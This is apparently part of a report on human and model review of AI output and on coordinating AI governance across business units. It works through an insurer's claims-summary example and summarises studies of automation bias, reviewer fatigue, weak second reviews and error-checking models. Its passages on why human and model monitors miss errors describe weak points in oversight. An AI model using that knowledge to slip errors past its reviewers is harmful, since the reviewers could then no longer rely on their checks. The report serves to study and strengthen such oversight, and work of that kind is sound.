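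If the insurer assigned one full-time handler, with 150 hours a month, to approve all 12,000 summaries, she would have 45 seconds for each. If she approved a summary that left out an exclusion, the record would show her name and a completed review, although nobody could review a summary properly in that time. Amer and colleagues argue that responsible oversight requires more than a human approval step, and that accountable people need information, time and authority.

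A reviewer with no personal responsibility for errors has less reason to look carefully. The insurer can hold her responsible for errors that a competent handler would have caught with the same evidence and time, and hold the manager who designed the review responsible for the rest. Stanford University similarly holds the user accountable for an agent that acts only for that user, and the service or business owner accountable for one that serves a department.

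IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override a system and how quickly they respond. An organisation can use these figures to spot reviews that have become a formality, but it can also use them as evidence against the reviewer. A handler who approves 300 summaries in an hour is almost certainly not reading them. Before disciplining her, the insurer should find out whether her manager assigned her that many.

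## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

The insurer assumes in its calculations that handlers catch 70% of the errors in the summaries they check. Experiments in which researchers planted errors in a model's output suggest that the real rate is lower.

### When people see wrong answers

Most of the randomised trials involve physicians. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw the model's unmodified recommendations, and the rest saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group shown errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for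 the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes the three cases without errors, so if those cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The training did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced it.

A model can improve people's work overall even if they miss most of its errors, and reviewers who don't know the answer themselves are badly placed to catch those errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer and its sources from a system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in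 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician finished with the right answer in only 31 of those, or 34%. In 48 of the 92, the physician had been right before seeing CORA's answer, and 31 stayed right. In the other 44, the physician was wrong both before and after, though some may have rejected CORA's answer as well.

Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking a model's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the model was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

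There is less evidence on programmers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists automation bias and fatigue in code reviewers as subjects that still need controlled studies.

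Comparable trials with lawyers are hard to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial court had noticed that some of the cases were invented, and the court's order relied on them. Sullivan & Cromwell's second review also missed invented citations. So qualified people can miss even complete fabrications, but nobody counts the ones that lawyers catch before filing.

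Experiments may overstate how often reviewers miss errors, because participants have no real patients or clients to protect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which a statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong answer. Experiments may also understate how often reviewers miss errors, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the Pakistani trial, where half of one group's cases contained one.

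If the insurer's handlers caught 44% of errors, as the video experts did, rather than 70%, about 134 errors a month would get through a check of every summary instead of 72. The break-even error rate for a $4 check would rise from 2.0% to 3.2%. None of these experiments involved claims summaries, so the insurer needs to measure its own handlers' detection rate.

### Earlier research on automation bias

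Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

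Reviewers do better in some settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. This implies that they rejected about three quarters, close to the insurer's assumption of 70%. A tenth of the patients still received unnecessary drugs.

Adding a human reviewer can also make the result worse than the model's own. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and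 colleagues found that, across many kinds of AI, a person and an AI system together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do well where the person alone was better than the AI. An insurer whose model is more accurate than its handlers therefore can't assume that letting them overrule it will reduce errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Attention declines during a long session. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 images for a hidden letter E. Their average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last. The number of letters they found did not fall significantly, but in a second experiment, inspectors found fewer in the last quarter than their average for the whole session. Participants in both experiments said their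 effort had not declined, so a manager who asks handlers whether they are still concentrating may get an honest but wrong answer. People are also especially likely to skip their own checks when they are busy, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The review explained automation bias by the way people divide limited attention.

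Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if the reviewers are alert. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, although the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. People who expect a cell to be healthy seem to need stronger evidence before they call it cancerous. Only 2% of the insurer's summaries contain a material error, so a handler has good reason to expect each one to be right. However, the 51% figure doesn't apply to handlers, because comparing a summary with a file is very different from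 judging a cell.

Reviewers also anchor on plausible suggestions, starting from the model's answer and not moving far enough away from it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. Direct exposure to the model's output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. This is a particular problem for organisations that send low-confidence cases to a person, because the reviewer may see the model's wrong answer along with the case.

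### Why a more reliable model can be harder to check

Suppose the vendor's next model cuts the insurer's error rate from 2% to 0.5%. A handler who checks 300 summaries a month would see one or two errors instead of six. She would get less practice at spotting them and have more reason to trust the next summary. If the vendor had fixed the obvious errors, the remaining ones would probably be subtler.

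*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports some evidence that people are more likely to miss a model's errors when the model is more accurate. Participants looked for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock model. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors left in 12,000 summaries |
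| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 70% | 72 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 18 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 36 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 60 |

In this example, the better model is the safer choice even if handlers catch no errors. But if detection falls to 40%, a model that makes a quarter as many errors leaves half as many in the finished work, so the improvement is smaller than the vendor's figures suggest. A smaller gain in accuracy might bring no improvement, since a model with a 1% error rate would leave more than 72 errors if detection fell below 40%.

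*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability justified. A reviewer may therefore wrongly change some good summaries from a more reliable model while missing its few real errors.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses errors, the obvious remedy is to add another. The share of outputs that are still wrong after both reviews is

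*p* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

where *p* is the model's error rate, *d*₁ is the share of errors the first reviewer catches, and *d*₂ is the share of the errors missed by the first reviewer that the second one catches.

| Arrangement | Outputs still wrong | Errors left in 12,000 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 2% | 240 |
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 0.6% | 72 |
| A second who catches 70% of what the first missed | 0.18% | 22 |
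| A second who catches 20% of what the first missed | 0.48% | 58 |

The 0.18% figure applies only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. They often don't, because an error subtle enough to fool one handler tends to fool her colleague too. The second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing that somebody has already approved the work.

Cymek tested whether people relax in this way. In the first experiment, pairs searched the same images for letters without seeing each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent searchers. In the second experiment, the second person saw marks supposedly made by a partner, which Cymek had scripted to be highly reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter, the script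 stopped marking the letters. Second inspectors then found an average of 3.1 of the nine letters and first inspectors found 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people make less effort when they see a colleague's results than that they catch fewer errors. Cymek also cites an earlier study in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. Hiding the first handler's verdict is worth doing because it costs the insurer almost nothing.

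The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects how many errors they catch. In the blood-cell experiment with 10% cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven people missed a larger share of the cancerous cells than a typical individual did. This happens whenever each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it. If three independent reviewers each have a 49% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it 48.5% of the time. If the insurer instead reopened a file whenever any of the three objected, it would catch 87% of errors, but with more false alarms.

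Checking every summary a second time, at four minutes each, would cost the insurer $32,000 a month. Even an independent second reviewer would prevent only about 50 errors, saving roughly $14,000. By the break-even formula, the insurer should reserve second reviews for files where an error would be severe.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green drew on older evidence to argue that people are often unable to do what such policies ask of them. An agency can then justify using a faulty system it should have rejected by pointing to the human check. The policies also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can oversee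 it.

The insurer could easily make this mistake. Suppose it is considering a cheaper model that is wrong in 6% of summaries. A manager points out that handlers will check every summary and, assuming they catch 70% of the errors, predicts a final error rate of 1.8%, just inside the 2% limit. If the insurer approves the model on that basis but handlers catch only 44% of the errors, the final rate will be 3.4%, and the insurer will have approved a model it should have turned down.

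Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that people may be unable to oversee a system in some settings, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But they treat these failures as reasons to design oversight better and to test whether it reduces harm.

Both positions require evidence that the oversight works. They differ mainly in what an organisation should do before it has that evidence. Green's answer seems right where errors are severe, because an untested review is a poor reason to approve a system that would be unacceptable without it. For low-stakes work, an organisation can reasonably start using the model and measure how well reviewers catch errors as it goes.

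### Do the proposed improvements work?

**Planted errors.** Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images to test screeners and to make threats seem less rare. An insurer could slip faulty summaries into a handler's queue and remove them before anyone makes a payment. If handlers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate for such errors would probably be between 55% and 82%. The result depends on how obvious the errors are, as the experts who rated teaching videos showed, so the insurer should copy real mistakes, including omissions.

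Feedback on known cases can also change how people judge the rest. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. One third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous in every group. When half of the known cells were cancerous, instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Those false alarms can add a lot of work when errors are rare. With 11,760 correct summaries a month, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate would have the insurer's handlers looking for errors in about 118 more correct summaries.

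Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When the researchers averaged nine people's estimates and corrected them using the known cases, the combined estimate missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Few organisations could assign nine reviewers to each output, but one handler's estimate could still help them decide which files to review again.

**Warnings.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on accuracy ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both measures together, so it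 can't show which one helped. The physicians may also simply have trusted the traffic light, which would leave them vulnerable when it was wrong.

Asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the model's answer should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to consult a model either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Those who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers planted no errors and the model was very accurate, so following it was usually wise. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where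 CORA wrongly contradicted it.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the clinicians' answers seemed to influence the model, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. To get two independent opinions, an organisation has to hide each party's answer from the other until both answers are complete.

Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the task herself. On high-value claims, the insurer could ask for less than a full judgment. For example, the handler could list the exclusions she expects to apply, then open the summary.

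Source links make checking quicker, and people who have them often do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited its sources while people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. People with the assistant were 6% more accurate than people without it and took over 25% less time per requirement on average, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citations.

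Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Still, a real source that doesn't quite support the claim may well be more dangerous than no source. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even when visual explanations were provided.

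A link can't lead to anything the model left out either, which is why the insurer's reviewers also get a list of exclusions. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a legal draft doesn't show when a precedent is missing, so reviewers can find it only by redoing the research.

People often suggest moving reviewers between tasks, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on people checking model output. The decline in search times in Cymek's study gives some reason to keep sessions short, but it doesn't show that an hour of a different kind of checking would restore attention. Reviewers who rotate too often may also lose the expertise they need to recognise errors.

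### Using another model as the reviewer

A model can check every output without getting tired. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) argues that people are so poor at monitoring rare failures that a model should do the first check. People would list the statements that must be true of an acceptable output, and the model would check each output against the list and send doubtful ones to a person. For the insurer, one statement might be "The summary mentions every exclusion that applies".

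Model reviewers also miss many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93 because they missed partly different errors, and the seven that none caught were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when an organisation combines reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar range on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

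How well an AI model reviews code can depend heavily on its effort setting. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to a widely used program. All the changes had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no combination of model and effort did better than 45%. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original request may not have required what a stricter test checked in 32 of the 55 changes. Two of the researchers work for a company whose software uses this kind of review.

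The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts about company accounts and could look up individual lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Similarly, a second model that checks an insurer's summary of a claim without seeing the claims file would probably be almost useless.

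An imperfect model reviewer can still save people time. Suppose one caught 55% of the errors in the insurer's 12,000 summaries and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones, figures close to Opus's best catch rate and the average false-alarm rate in the code experiment. It would flag about 1,190 summaries, of which 132 would contain errors, compared with 24 in a random selection of the same size. Handlers could check the flagged summaries in 79 hours and, at a detection rate of 70%, would catch 92 errors. But 148 errors would still get through, twice as many as if handlers checked everything. A model's comments also may not help people find the worst errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which they helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

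Explanations can make a model reviewer wrongly reject more good answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. Some recommendations came with a trace, a written account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken to check its work. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without a trace, but they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones without a trace and 60% with a detailed one.

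More detailed traces increased false rejections mainly in three open-weight models. One of them, from Alibaba, went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96% with the most elaborate trace, and was about as confident when wrong as when right. Two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced false rejections in all five models, although detailed traces still made the three open-weight models more likely to reject recommendations.

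The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a polished trace could hide an error that was harder to find. False rejections like those in the experiment would still be a serious problem for the insurer. A model reviewer that rejected 60% of the correct summaries would send about 7,000 back to the handlers every month, and they would need about 470 hours to check them.

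## How do organisations coordinate AI use across their units?

The insurer's claims team has limits, tests and a review rule for its summaries. Customer service has separate rules for its chatbot, and so does the software team for its agent. Nobody has yet decided who keeps a list of all these uses, who must tell other teams about a fault that could affect them, or who can switch off a model that several teams share.

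### Three ways to divide the decisions

Under central approval, one committee or office decides which use cases may go ahead and on what terms. With independent units, each department or subsidiary decides for itself. In a mixed form, the centre sets minimum rules and the units decide within them. Few organisations fit one of these descriptions exactly, but the three forms differ in four practical ways.

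| | Central approval | Independent units | Mixed form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory of use cases | The centre lists what it has approved | Each unit keeps its own list, or none | Units enter every use in one register |
| Thresholds | The centre sets them | Each unit sets its own | Units set them and may be stricter than the centre's minimum, but not laxer |
| Incident records | A central team holds them | They stay in the unit | Units investigate and send a copy to a common record |
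| Power to stop a system | The centre | The head of the unit | The unit for its own use, the centre for anything shared |

A central committee can apply one standard to everybody, but it may know too little about claims or marketing to set a sensible reliability threshold for either. Independent units know their own work, but a fault that one unit finds can keep harming another unit's customers. A mixed form, in which units follow central minimum rules and decide the rest themselves, works only if those rules stay short, because long ones leave the units little to decide.

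Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. The company is presumably the luxury-goods group LVMH, since five of the nine researchers work there. The company's responsible AI charter formally applied to every unit, but in 2024 it was still working out how to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it.

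Marketing, forecasting and customer service teams worked to different risk thresholds, which is reasonable in itself because their errors do different amounts of harm. The reporting problems were more serious. High-risk projects often had no single route for raising a concern, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group. The group had helped to develop more than half of the AI systems in use, so one fault could easily have affected several units. The study used interviews and documents and did not measure error rates, so it doesn't show how many failures resulted.

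The researchers propose a mixed form, which they have not tested. The centre would define roles and provide templates, tools, training and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses. The units would monitor their own systems and report incidents. The researchers advise prioritising visibility over control, so that the group at least knows where its units use AI, who evaluates it and how.

### FinCo's review committees

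*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) describes what happened at FinCo, a pseudonym for a global financial services company with semi-independent business units. It is based on interviews with 17 of the company's leaders in 2025. The briefing comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), which member companies fund.

In late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved generative AI tools to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives were alarmed, because a data breach could be disastrous for a financial company. FinCo wrote a set of principles, including privacy by design and no automated decision-making. Its board then asked for a comprehensive policy, which took almost a year, involved hundreds of people and was already out of date when they finished it.

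FinCo also set up AI Review Committees with members from several departments. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. For experiments, the company built FinGPT, an internal gateway to approved language models. It blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

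A year later, innovation had almost stopped. One low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, although FinCo had designed it for safe experiments. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria without coordinating them. On the committees, members focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who spoke for new opportunities.

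Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors pitched their products directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels. Unapproved use became more common than it had been before the committees existed. The board then ordered an urgent redesign of the whole arrangement. Van der Meulen and colleagues do not describe the new design or report whether it worked.

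A queue can explain a six-month wait that monthly meetings alone can't. If a committee can decide ten proposals a month but receives 15, 60 are waiting after a year, and a new one waits six months however simple it is. If ten of the 15 were low-risk and were settled with a short form, the committee would consider only five a month and no queue would build up.

FinCo's leaders saw frustrated teams turn to unapproved tools, which is good evidence that a slow approval process can push people towards them. It is weaker evidence that the committees made unapproved use more common overall. Generative AI was spreading quickly in most companies at the time, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and the briefing gives no counts of unapproved use from before or after.

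### Minimum viable governance and risk tiers

Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend "minimum viable governance", the least governance that manages risk effectively while letting an organisation find and pursue opportunities. Longer waits for decisions and more unapproved AI use are signs of too much governance, where the rules impede innovation more than they reduce risk. If incidents increase or the organisation's records have gaps, it may have too little governance and face unacceptable risk.

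These signs need interpretation. Reported incidents also rise when staff become more willing to report them, and few employees volunteer that they are using a forbidden tool.

The briefing gives four criteria for judging any committee, policy or platform: whether the organisation can change or abolish it as conditions change, whether it builds in oversight instead of relying on approvals, whether it fits with the other controls, and whether it takes account of the harm delay can cause. One healthcare organisation built oversight into its platform by routing requests through software that logs every exchange, checks for hallucinations and filters out policy violations. FinCo required two sign-offs before anybody could use FinGPT, even though it had some similar controls. Automatic checks will miss some hallucinations, but reviewers can later examine a random sample of the logged exchanges.

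Another highly regulated organisation sorted its projects into three risk tiers. The table adds examples from the insurer.

| Tier | What the organisation required | Example at the insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Teams went ahead on their own with approved tools | Notes of internal meetings |
| Middle | Teams could use a self-service platform with preset controls | Draft letters that an employee edits and sends |
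| High | Full committee oversight | The customer chatbot, and the agent that changes live systems |

Staff used a simple form to assign each project to a tier, and they could review the form without waiting for a meeting. The organisation also merged or closed committees as it learned which ones it needed.

The form is the weak point, because a team that wants a quick answer has a reason to describe its project as harmless. The insurer could replace teams' ratings of their own risk with factual questions, such as whether a customer can act on the output before an employee sees it, or whether the output affects what anybody is paid. A "yes" to either would put the project in the high tier. Risk staff could also compare a random tenth of the low-tier forms with what the teams are doing.

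The organisation periodically re-examined approved projects to see whether their risk had changed. One leader, imagining a project a year on, said that "if this initiative really grows legs, we're going to revisit it". A review on a fixed date may come too late. At the insurer, customer service added questions about cover to the chatbot two months after its approval, so a review at twelve months would have come ten months after the change. The insurer therefore also re-examines a project whenever it gains a new task, data source or group of users.

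### When slower central review is worthwhile

The drawbacks of a delay are usually easier to see than the harm it prevents. FinCo's leaders could point to a prototype that waited six months, but not to customers whom a rejected chatbot would have misled. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest tracking the time to a decision alongside the number of risk incidents. This is a good idea, but the comparison will tend to favour speed, because an organisation can record every wait but notices only some of its incidents.

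A rough calculation can help show whether a committee review is worth the delay. The insurer's claims summaries save $48,000 a month, so waiting three months for a quarterly committee costs $144,000. If a bad launch could cost $2 million in repayments and fines, the review is worth the wait only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 7.2 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a new system that nobody has tested. A tool that writes meeting notes might save $2,000 a month, so a six-month wait would cost $12,000. If the worst plausible error would cost $10,000, the wait would cost more than the error even if the review were certain to prevent it.

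The benefit comes from the reviewers' work, not from the time a proposal spends in a queue. If a committee spends four hours on a proposal that has waited three months, the insurer could get the same protection much sooner by holding more meetings. Waiting has some value if other companies' experience or a test on real cases will provide new information in the meantime.

A central office can also see risks that individual units can't. If ten units use the same vendor, each may judge that it could cope with a day's outage, but the company might not cope if all ten stopped on the same day. A unit also receives most of the savings from its own projects but shares any damage to the company's reputation with every other unit. Both are reasons to keep central review for some decisions, even where the units know their work better.

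At a roundtable held by the law firm Loeb, participants from companies with central structures and from companies where the units kept responsibility both named speed as a main source of friction. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that approval can be slow even when units make their own decisions.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often organise risk management into three lines of defence. Operators run a system and manage its risks day to day. Risk staff set standards and challenge the operators' decisions. Internal auditors, who should be independent of both, check whether the arrangement works.

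At the insurer, the claims manager and her handlers measure the error rate and correct the errors they find. The risk department can reject a limit it considers too lax. An auditor might pick 50 summaries marked as reviewed in the records and check whether the reviewer opened each file. This way, the people who benefit from a system are not the only ones who judge it.

Three lines give much less protection if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the claims team reports an error rate of 1%, the risk department copies the figure into its quarterly report, and the auditors confirm that the report arrived on time. Three departments have signed off on the figure, but only the claims team has read any summaries. To avoid this, the risk department could mark 50 summaries itself, and the auditors could draw their own sample. Staff in each line may also check less carefully because they expect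 the others to catch mistakes, much as the second inspectors in Cymek's experiment spent less time on each image.

Risk staff can also arrive too late to be useful. A financial services firm that van der Meulen and colleagues studied put a risk officer in its data platform teams from the first day, and the officer attended all their operations meetings. The platform later passed a full audit with no findings, though such a result is better evidence that a team followed its procedures than that its output was accurate. An officer who joins early can object before a design becomes expensive to change. However, someone who helped design a system may be reluctant to criticise it later, so somebody else should approve its release.

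A small firm can't staff three lines. It could have one person run the system, another check a sample, and an outside accountant or consultant look at the records once a year.

### Unapproved use

These arrangements don't cover an employee who pastes a claims file into a chatbot on her phone. The insurer doesn't know the chatbot's error rate, has no record if something goes wrong, and can't switch it off.

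Many companies first considered a ban. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,000 organisations in which more than 60% were considering a permanent ban on ChatGPT. A ban is simple to announce and may be right for confidential data, but employees still have the same work to do and are still tempted to use the tool. Joshi and colleagues recommend combining limits on external tools with a sandbox, a controlled environment where staff can try out ideas safely. FinCo had something similar in FinGPT, but employees had to wait for two sign-offs to use it, while they could open a public chatbot in seconds.

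The insurer could begin by asking staff what they already use, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble for anything they declare within a month. The answers would go into the register and also show what staff need. If 30 handlers have been using an outside chatbot to translate customers' letters, an approved translation tool would probably reduce unapproved use more than another warning. The promise should not cover deliberate misconduct, such as selling customers' data.

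### Two teams and one faulty model

The insurer's units are independent at first. The claims unit allows up to 2% of its summaries to contain an error that changes a payment, while customer service allows wrong answers in 0.5% of chatbot conversations. These limits don't need to be equal, because claims handlers can still catch a faulty summary before paying, and the limits allow similar numbers of errors, 240 a month in claims and 200 in customer service.

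In September, the vendor updates the model that both teams use. The new version sometimes applies a policy's original wording after the customer has agreed to an amendment. One policy in ten has an amendment, and the model makes this mistake in 6% of those cases. The claims team gets 72 more faulty summaries a month, which raises its error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. The chatbot answers 3,000 questions about cover each month, and 300 of them concern amended policies. About 18 customers a month therefore get an answer based on wording that no longer applies.

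Neither team exceeds its limit. Reviewers in claims catch about six of the faulty summaries and work out what they have in common. The claims manager tells handlers to read every amendment themselves, records the fault as "outdated wording" and considers the matter closed. Each month, customer service reads 300 conversations about cover and sees one or two of the bad answers. It records them as "wrong answer, cover", along with errors that have other causes. If customer service takes three months to recognise the pattern, 54 customers will have received wrong answers after the claims team understood the fault.

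With a shared error vocabulary, both teams would give the same error the same label, such as "superseded policy text", and grade its severity on the same scale. The label should describe what the model did, because labels such as "bad summary" and "bad chat" hide a common cause. Anyone who searched the incident records for that label would then find both teams' cases.

The claims manager could use a **common register** to find out whom to warn. It lists each use case with its owner, its model version, the documents and tools it shares with other uses, its limits, and the people who can stop it. When she looks up the model, she finds the chatbot and an assistant she had never heard of, which the sales team uses to prepare quotations. The register is reliable only if its entries are complete, so the IT department compares it with the vendor's monthly bill, which shows which departments are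 sending requests to a model.

A stop rule would set out who has to act when a shared model develops a fault. Any unit could stop its own use at once. A unit that reproduced a fault would have to tell every owner in the register the same day, even if the unit was within its own limit. The other owners would then have one working day to test for the fault or send the affected work to staff. A named executive could stop the model for everybody. The rule would require warnings only for reproduced faults, because owners who received 30 warnings a month about odd answers would soon stop reading them.

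The two managers may still disagree. Customer service wants to return to the previous version, while claims prefers the new one because it overlooks fewer exclusions. Both teams connect to the model through a single setting, so neither can change it without affecting the other. If the units were independent, whoever controlled the setting would probably choose the version for both. Under the stop rule, customer service sends questions about amended policies to employees, who spend five minutes on each, or 25 hours a month in total. Meanwhile, IT gives each team its own setting, so each can use the version it prefers for as long as the vendor offers both.

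Central approval alone would not have solved this problem. A committee might have approved both uses in the spring and heard nothing more, because no team had exceeded a limit that required it to report.

### How common these arrangements are

Surveys show that more organisations have formal AI policies and named people responsible for AI, but they contain little detail on which structures organisations use to coordinate it. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, received answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Of these, 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. Nearly two thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 84% of firms said they had an accountable person for their AI framework.

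Having a policy or an owner is much easier than being able to stop a system. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, while 28% named the board or executives. Some respondents' organisations may have a stop procedure they had not heard of, but it is unlikely to help much in an emergency if security staff don't know about it.

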